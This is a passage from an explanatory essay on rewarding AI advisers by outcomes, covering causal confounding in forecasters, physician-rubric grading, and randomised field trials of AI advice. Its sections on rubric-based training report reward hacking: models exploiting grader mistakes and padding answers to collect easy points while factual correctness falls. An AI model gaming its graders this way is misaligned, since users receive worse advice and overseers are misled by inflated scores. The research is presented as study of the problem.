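Suppose the two outcomes are that the accountant earns at least her old salary in three years, and that she would make the same choice again. The forecaster gives the café a 25 per cent chance of the first and a 60 per cent chance of the second. For the market stall alongside her old job, the chances are 80 and 45 per cent. The stall wins by 0.59 to 0.46 if the outcomes are weighted 0.4 and 0.6, but the café wins by 0.57 to 0.49 if the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The developer would have to choose the weights even if the forecasts were perfect.

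None of these forecasting studies scored a plan. Their questions concern public events, such as politics, business and sport, and the news won't cover personal outcomes like whether the accountant is glad she opened her café. Chandak and colleagues found that their training also made probabilities more reliable on general-knowledge and science tests, so some of the skill carries over. A developer could add records closer to personal decisions, such as what became of people who registered a business, but this leads to a worse problem.

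### Forecasting who does well is a different task

Suppose 1,000 accountants are thinking of opening a café. Three hundred of them have family money to fall back on, but the records do not show which ones. The table shows how many make each choice and what proportion are content three years later.

| | Open the café | Keep the job |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with family money | 240 choose this, 70% content | 60 choose this, 80% content |
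| 700 without | 140 choose this, 30% content | 560 choose this, 50% content |
| Among those who chose it | 55% content | 53% content |
| If all 1,000 did it | 42% content | 59% content |

Opening a café makes both groups less likely to be content. But most people who open one have family money, and people with family money do better whatever they choose. A forecaster trained on these records would correctly predict that 55 per cent of café owners will be content, against 53 per cent of those who keep their jobs. It would earn the best possible Brier score for the information it has. A developer who used its forecasts as a reward would train the adviser to recommend opening the café, although doing so lowers the chance of contentment by 17 percentage points on average.

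In the notation of causal inference, the forecaster has learned P(content | opens), which is 0.55, but an adviser needs P(content | do(opens)), which is 0.42. The "do" means that something outside the person's own situation settles the choice, as advice does when it changes somebody's mind. Without advice, 620 of the accountants would keep their jobs, and 328 of them would end up content. If an adviser persuaded all 620 to open cafés instead, 210 would end up content.

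More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 55 per cent more precise. Records that also showed who had family money would help, because the forecaster could then compare 70 with 80 per cent and 30 with 50, and the job would have the higher figure in both comparisons. But people also base their choices on things that nobody records, such as a landlord's private promise or a suspicion that their employer is in trouble.

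*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) builds the problem into artificial data. A variable Z affects both a control X, which a user can set, and an outcome Y. The user asks for a forecast with X at its planned value, asks again with X slightly higher, and takes the difference as the effect of X. Because the researchers wrote the equations, they know the true effect and can compare. In the simplest case with Z hidden, the best forecast from X alone changes by

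true effect + (effect of Z on Y) × cov(X, Z) / var(X)

for each unit of X. The second term vanishes only if Z does not matter or has nothing to do with X, which is what an experiment ensures.

Training an adviser against such a forecaster would make the error worse, because the adviser would be rewarded for recommending whatever successful people tend to do. If well-funded owners buy expensive espresso machines, recommending one would raise the forecast, even though buying it would cost the accountant money and leave her no better funded.

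Asking the forecaster about both branches, "if she opens" and "if she stays", doesn't solve the problem either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a forecast can be checked only for the branch that happens, and that the forecast may itself determine which branch that is. If the forecaster tells the accountant her café would fail, she may not open it, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was wrong.

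Current models may also be poor at this kind of reasoning. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds, which researchers can run twice, with and without a change. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much less accurately when the researchers told it that a government had switched to a republic. Its accuracy barely changed when they gave it a placebo sentence instead.

### What experiments could repair

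If a coin flip decided which of the 1,000 accountants opened a café, family money would not affect the choice. The records would then show roughly 42 and 59 per cent, and a forecaster trained on them would learn the right comparison.

Researchers can't order people to open cafés, but they can use a coin toss to nudge them, as in Levitt's study. Suppose heads raises the proportion who open a café by 10 percentage points and lowers the proportion who are content by 1.7 percentage points. If the coin affects contentment only by changing the decision, opening a café lowers the chance of contentment by 1.7/0.10, or 17 points, among the people the coin swayed. The 1.7-point effect may be more useful for training an adviser, since it includes people who ignore the nudge, but a study would need about 13,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

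Natural experiments take less work because the assignment has already happened. If a bank lends to applicants who score 600 or more, those at 599 and 601 are nearly alike, but only those at 601 get a loan for a café. Oversubscribed grant schemes that choose recipients by lottery are better still. But each natural experiment covers only one choice and one kind of person, and the bank's records provide little evidence about applicants far from the cut-off.

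A developer could collect many such results, train a forecaster to predict the difference between the groups, and then test it on studies held back from training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly proposes training a predictor on statements marked with "do", so that it learns to treat an imposed choice differently from an observed one. The marks help only if whoever writes them knows what causes what. Published experiments could supply some of that knowledge, but they are far rarer than news stories, and few concern decisions like the accountant's.

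The economic model separates the two kinds of prediction because its equations specify what each decision changes, but those equations may be wrong or leave things out. One reasonable combination would use the forecaster only for events that the accountant's choice cannot affect, such as whether interest rates will rise or a new tram stop will open nearby. The economic model would then calculate how those events would affect her savings under each answer. Developers can already check forecasts of such events, since many questions about them resolve every month.

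## Health advice graded by physicians' checklists

Experts often know from experience roughly what results advice will have. A doctor who has seen hundreds of feverish babies has a good idea of what to tell a worried parent, without any forecaster or economic model. Having a doctor read every answer would be far too slow for training, so developers ask experts to write a rubric in advance, which lists the criteria for a good answer and the points for each. A language model then checks each new answer against the rubric.

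### Scoring an answer by hand

The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI published in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

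Good features earn points and errors lose them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available).

One user in HealthBench writes only "My baby has a fever." *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on rubrics, describes the two criteria that apply, each worth 5 points. The first requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the recommendation in text. The second requires it either to ask for the facts needed to tell whether this is an emergency or to cover the likely possibilities. A hypothetical third criterion could subtract 6 points for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children.

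The reply "How old is your baby? If under three months, hard to wake or struggling to breathe, go to a hospital now" meets both positive criteria, so it scores 10/10, or 1. If it also suggested aspirin, it would score (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. A reply that only recommended rest and fluids would score 0. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations.

Some criteria apply in only one country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, where the emergency number, the guidelines and the ingredients of cough syrup differ. They compared the adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. The rankings of 18 models were much the same under both, but 17.7 per cent of verdicts differed on the criteria that had changed, compared with 7.3 per cent when the same text was graded twice. The translation is probably adequate for comparing models, but training on it would teach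 a model some foreign rules.

### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55 to 75 per cent of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, was 0.709 out of a maximum of 1.

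Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why they disagreed. The physicians split in 22.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

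Random mistakes by the grader would mostly average out in training, but a model could learn to exploit systematic ones.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 67.2. On a subset of harder conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0 and GPT-5 scored 46.2.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for length. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the launch results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff, and 48.1 outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test, ran its own models on it, and deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations.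 In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026) included the test in a larger collection of health benchmarks.

The physicians wrote their replies without seeing the rubric, and a physician who answers only the question will miss points for extra detail that a colleague thought worth listing. Their scores therefore don't show that physicians give bad advice more than half the time. But rubrics don't explain the whole difference between physicians and models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians compared replies directly and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above those written by other physicians.

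### From a test to a reward

A score between 0 and 1 can also serve as a training signal. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such scores to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Physicians' rubrics are scarce, so they had stronger models write most of the rubrics from a reference answer to each question. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.9 if about avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

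Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall. It raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 per cent (relative) compared with a judge that gave marks without a rubric.

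In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
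| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, but only when the model had a good answer to work from, so the process still required expertise.

These gains may not mean better advice, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, which favours a model trained to satisfy rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also graded both the training and the main tests, so any grading mistake the model learned to exploit would have raised its test score too. Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller relative gain, up to 7 per cent, on a multiple-choice science test, which has neither problem.

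### Satisfying the list without serving the patient

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier work, tests for both problems. The researchers trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a much more accurate judge, and had three leading models check the verdicts. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had started to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

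The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. The three checkers compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the better judge. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

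The likely reason is that it is easier to list facts an answer should include than ways it could go wrong. About 90 per cent of the points in these rubrics were for including something, compared with 76 per cent in HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they observed a pattern but did not directly test this explanation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did test one possible cause, which is that the points are added up. One rubric in its training data, for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, but just repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8. A model that can't reliably judge how urgent a case is can make up the lost points with easy remarks.

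The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing answers and regrading them. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total points. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether an answer gets the main decision right for that user. Its answers became about four times as long. It wrote 10,890 characters to the parent with the feverish baby and met neither criterion. Limiting the length of answers during training barely helped.

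Giving points for groups of criteria did help. For the car accident, the researchers sorted the 32 criteria into four groups, such as recognising the emergency and explaining possible causes. An answer earned a group's points only if it met all the group's requirements and avoided a stated failure, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. This raised the score on the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8. Giving a single mark for the whole rubric, the method that Gunjal and colleagues preferred, led to almost the same score, 36.7. Both scores were still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

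A model trained to imitate a set of example answers did better than models trained with any of these rewards. It scored 66.3 on the main decision and roughly matched the best rubric reward on the detailed criteria, though its score on medical exam questions fell. Imitation had come last in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, so the choice of example answers probably matters a lot.

Language models did all the grading in both studies, and their estimates of the damage differed. When the judge was related to the one used in training, the score on the main decision fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. The trained models were also much smaller than those people use for health advice. The evidence is strong enough that a developer should keep some physicians' criteria out of training and regularly check the model against them. As another precaution, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria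 at random during training so that the model cannot rely on any fixed list.

### The same advice in people's hands

A rubric grades only the text of an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people use such answers, in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of symptoms and imagined having them. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search.

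| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used the models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They did worse at naming conditions; the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

When people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of conversations, down from 95 per cent when they were given the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People's final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by about 34 percentage points. The models had suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct,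 and people were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. In OpenAI's comparison, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for missing context than physicians did. That should reduce the first loss but may not reduce the second. The participants were also not ill, and a frightened person might read either more carefully or less carefully than they did.

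Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. Their success rates across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. A developer who wanted to include the patient's understanding in a rubric score could not rely on this kind of simulation to measure it.

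### Clinicians with an AI safety net

Clinicians may be better placed than the public to use a model's advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health worked with OpenAI on the study. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks their notes as they write. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice they can ignore, and red for a warning they must read before continuing.

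Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The tool read the notes automatically, so clinicians did not have to know what to ask. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Even with the new version, the effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

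In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool may still have affected patients' health, since the study had fewer than the roughly 24,000 patients per group needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may change few outcomes. Some of the improvement the reviewers found may also have been in the notes rather than the care, since they judged the records.

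GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, also reviewed the visits. It put the reduction in treatment errors at 22 per cent, while the physicians put it at 13 per cent. A developer who used its reviews as a reward would have overestimated the benefit, and a count of errors does not show whether patients recovered.

### Criteria that need more than the text

The two studies help to show which criteria a physician can write for an answer and which would require following the patient.

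| Aim | What a grader can check in the text | What the text does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The advice fits the patient | The answer asks about age and temperature | A symptom that the parent never mentions |
| The parent understands it | The answer puts the warning signs first, in plain words | Which of the suggestions the parent remembers |
| The parent can follow it | The answer gives the right emergency number | Whether the parent can get to a clinic |
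| The baby recovers | The answer follows current guidelines | Whether the baby would have recovered anyway |

Physicians' checklists are still valuable because medical guidelines rest partly on trials and on records of what happened to earlier patients. When a physician writes that an infant with a fever needs urgent care, that criterion draws on the outcomes of thousands of other infants. A checklist can therefore bring evidence from real outcomes into training without waiting for new results, as long as someone has already studied similar cases.

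Advisers on small businesses have much less of this evidence. They could agree that an answer to the accountant should ask about the café's rent and warn her that a lease is hard to leave. A criterion such as "suggests trying a market stall first", however, assumes that the cautious answer is better. If the advisers disagree about that, they can leave the criterion out, but then the rubric would measure how thorough the two answers are without showing which one she should follow.

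Experts can also compare whole answers without a rubric. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' advice on well-being with the most popular advice on Reddit in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and rated it more effective and warmer. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. This is decent evidence that advice from a model looks no worse to experts than advice from a forum. But the experts were only predicting whether the advice would work. The models in Bean and colleagues' study would have done well on a similar test, since they answered much better on their own than the people they helped did.

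### Making a few expert judgements go further

Expert judgement is expensive in any form. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and few other fields could afford that many reviews. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how effective fewer reviews would be.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for experiments in AI safety research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the experts, which made it practical to measure how much each model improved when an expert graded every answer. In the methods that relied less on the expert, a model as strong as the one being trained did most of the grading. From time to time, the researchers paused to collect the expert's written assessments of recent answers and used them to correct the grader.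 The table shows how much of the full improvement each method achieved.

| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

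For research plans, a grader using the rubric did no better than one using its own judgement. Training the grader to reproduce the expert's reasoning worked much better, while training it on the expert's scores alone made it easier to exploit. A short list apparently can't capture everything an expert knows, at least when the same list is used for every story or plan. Rubrics for individual questions might have done better, but the versions Ye and Benton tried helped little.

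Human experts may be harder to imitate than Claude models, which write long and fairly consistent assessments on demand. If the result carries over to human experts, it would make their feedback practical in many more fields. Grading every story would have taken roughly 150,000 expert judgements, and a twentieth of that is about 7,500. At 15 minutes each, those would take a business adviser about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

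The adviser would still be rating advice before its results are known. It might be better to spend part of that year on questions from former clients whose cafés have since closed or survived, and have the adviser explain which advice would have helped in each case. The grader would then also learn from some hindsight, though still without evidence of what would have happened under different advice.

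## Field trials that follow people after the advice

A field trial can show, on average, what would have happened under different advice. Researchers randomly assign people to receive different advice or none, then measure how they are doing weeks or months later. The study of Penda Health's clinics did this for medical care. Other researchers have run trials of advice on personal problems and small businesses, where experts have much less evidence on which to base a checklist.

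### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject, and a computer then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen subject and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete actions, or included the participant's personal details. People assigned to the ninth version, the control group, talked about a hobby instead. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later.

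Of the people who received personal advice, 75.6 per cent said they had followed it. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed them. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and over 60 per cent followed advice that an automated grader rated as consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

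The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on matters such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one well-being score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Relative to where each group started, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower immediately after the conversation than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage from the advice was probably very small. Giving the model personal details raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05, but this only brought those participants level with the control group.

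Without the control group, the personal advice would have looked much more effective. Participants who followed it gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who did not. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained 0.17 more than those who ignored them. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better. A developer who rewarded a model whenever users followed its advice would have rewarded a 16-percentage-point rise in following advice, even though well-being stayed the same.

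The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is broader than the evidence. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether advice is better than no conversation. General well-being is also a coarse measure of whether advice helped. Someone who books an appointment about a suspicious mole may be far better off three weeks later without feeling any happier. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and the researchers did not formally calculate how many people they needed. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies, which made up about 0.09 per cent of the model's messages. The results provide little evidence about people in crisis, or about people who consult a newer model every evening for months.

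### A business mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Profits are a more concrete outcome than well-being. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, instructed to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a business training guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers then asked the owners about revenue and profit four times over two months.

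On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on an index of revenue and profit. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. It fell to −0.01 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values more strictly.

The average combines opposite results for two groups. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version since published in *Management Science*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10 per cent worse, and may have made those above the median do over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a p-value of 0.02 compared with 0.09 for the gain after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects. They had planned this comparison before seeing the results, and the difference between the groups also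 remained significant after the correction. The result was still surprising because earlier experiments with narrower tasks, such as writing business text, had found that AI helped weaker workers most.

Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar answers. A program trained to guess from the assistant's answers whether an owner was a strong or weak performer did no better than chance. The groups differed in which of the roughly two dozen suggestions they acted on. Of the weaker performers without the assistant, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes. The share was 11.8 percentage points higher for weaker performers with it. Stronger performers more often described changes specific to their business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

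Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger performers were better at picking out the useful suggestions. This is plausible, but they developed the explanation after seeing the results and did not randomly assign owners to cut prices or rent out gaming equipment. Discounts and advertising also cost money immediately and may not bring in customers until after a two-month study ends.

If their explanation is right, any reward based on profits has a problem, because the same list of five suggestions could raise one owner's profits and lower another's. A reward model given only the list would learn that it was worth about nothing, so it would also need information about the owner. A model trained with that information might learn to recommend the one change that suited a particular business and omit the generic ones. This would probably help the accountant too, since a first-time café owner may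 not know which of five ideas will work on her street. Nobody has tested whether training on profits would produce such a model.

### Two apps with better results

Trials of apps designed to improve mental health have been more encouraging. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students either to get an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list (by 0.33 standard deviations), less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

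Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. Students on the waiting list knew they had received nothing, so some of the benefit may come from being given an app at all, or from students wanting to give helpful answers. Except for positive emotions, the significant main results have p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence in a trial with around a dozen outcomes.

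The evidence from Mexico is stronger. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) offered the app Mindsurf to half of 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress. Mindsurf combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, access to the app improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, and 50 per cent of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62 per cent in the control group. Women with the app also slept slightly longer and missed less work. The researchers declared no financial ties to the company. Telling a random subset of participants what the study expected to find did not make the effect larger.

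| Trial | What the comparison group had | Last follow-up | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | 2–3 weeks | Well-being, −0.02 |
| Otis and colleagues | A business guide | About 2 months | Revenue and profit, 0.05 or −0.01 |
| Cachia and colleagues | A place on a waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive emotions, 0.33 |
| Angelucci and colleagues | App access after six months | 6 months | Mental health, 0.29 |

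These results are compatible because the trials made different comparisons. The two successful trials compared repeated use of a specialised app with no app, whereas the British trial compared one conversation with another. The Mexican participants also had more room to improve than the general population because they were in distress. A conversation about a hobby might have helped them too, but it probably wouldn't have produced an improvement of 0.29 standard deviations that lasted six months.

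The Mexican trial also tested whether continued use is a good measure of benefit. The share of women using the app fell from 82 per cent in the first week to under 10 per cent by six months, but most of the improvement in their mental health remained. In a second experiment, the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six. Use rose by 39 per cent, but the women's mental health was no better. They had probably learned most of what they needed in the first weeks, such as a sleep routine or a breathing exercise, and could keep using it without the app. A developer who rewarded return visits would have missed most of this benefit.

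Expert opinion was not a reliable substitute for the trial either. Economists and mental health specialists predicted that the app would improve mental health by about 0.13 standard deviations in the early weeks, less than half the measured effect.

### How many people one comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two kinds of advice leaves people better off, and gives each kind to n people. If d is the true difference in standard deviations, then the number needed in each group is

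n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting an effect of 0.3, like that of the Mexican app, takes about 180 people per group. An effect of 0.1 takes 1,600, and an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

These figures are for a single comparison, and real trials usually test several outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial of relationship advice at Google DeepMind. The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.3, more than twice the number the formula gives, because they wanted at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting such effects and allowed for testing many outcomes. Measuring well-being before the advice can reduce the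 number of people needed. If scores before and after the advice have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half.

Training requires many comparisons. Each shopping assistant in the hindsight experiments learned from 10,000 of them. If each comparison involved a difference of 0.1 and needed its own trial, the developer would need 32 million people in total.

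A reward model can average over many uncertain comparisons, so it can learn without settling each one. The developer could give each of two answers to a different person and record who fared better. With a true difference of 0.1, the person who received the better answer would come out ahead only about 53 per cent of the time. Averaging would still reveal the effects of habits that recur in thousands of conversations, such as asking about savings before recommending a risk, but almost nothing about whether the accountant should try a market stall.

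Trials are therefore much better suited to comparing two models, or two habits of one model, than two answers. Luettgau and colleagues assigned each person who received advice some combination of the three possible instructions. This let them use all of these participants to test each instruction, with about 1,000 people on each side of the comparison. A developer could use the same design to test whether a new model should ask more questions or offer fewer suggestions, and then use ordinary training methods to teach the model the habit that helped.

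### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A larger trial doesn't shorten the wait for results. Economists have the same problem with job training, whose effects on earnings can take a decade to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. The method has three steps:

1. In older records that contain both early and late outcomes, estimate h(S, X), the average late outcome for people with early outcomes S and background X.
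2. Run a new experiment and measure only the early outcomes.
3. Calculate h for every participant and compare the groups' averages.

Suppose older records followed people who had considered starting a business, and showed that their contentment after three years, on a scale from 0 to 100, was on average

20 + 2 × (months of expenses in savings) + 4 × (mood from 0 to 10),

with savings and mood measured after three months. A new trial gives some people the encouraging answer about a café and others the discouraging one. Three months later, the encouraged group has six months of savings and a mood of 7, so its index is 60. The discouraged group has ten months of savings and a mood of 6, for an index of 64. The discouraging answer appears better by 4 points, almost three years before anyone can measure the real outcome.

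In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that employment over the first six quarters could have stood in for employment over nine years. An index based on those six quarters also reduced the standard error by 35 per cent, as would a sample 2.4 times as large, because it leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

The key assumption is that the early measures capture everything about the advice that matters later. Once we know someone's savings, mood and background, knowing which answer she received must not help predict her contentment in three years. The assumption fails if many people in the encouraged group have signed five-year leases, because a lease affects the next few years but isn't captured by the savings or mood measures. Adding a question about leases would fix this gap. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two further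 assumptions. The experiment must assign the advice at random, given what the researchers know about each person, and the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new trial.

Hidden causes can bias the index, just as they bias a forecaster's predictions. If family money makes people more cheerful after three months and more content after three years, the index would overstate the long-term benefit of an answer that only improved the accountant's mood. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme version called the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measure but makes the late outcome worse.

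Online platforms have the most experience with such predictions, which mostly work there. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. But the early data identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days. Overall agreement is probably high because many changes had no clear effect at either date.

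*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most thought that changes rarely help early and harm later, or the reverse. But they identified exceptions, including changes to content quality, the category that seems closest to advice. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

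### How training can break the index

An index can be accurate for evaluating advice and still fail as a reward. One workshop participant gave an example of what the platforms call metric gaming. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but this would not make people any more likely to be active on day 60.

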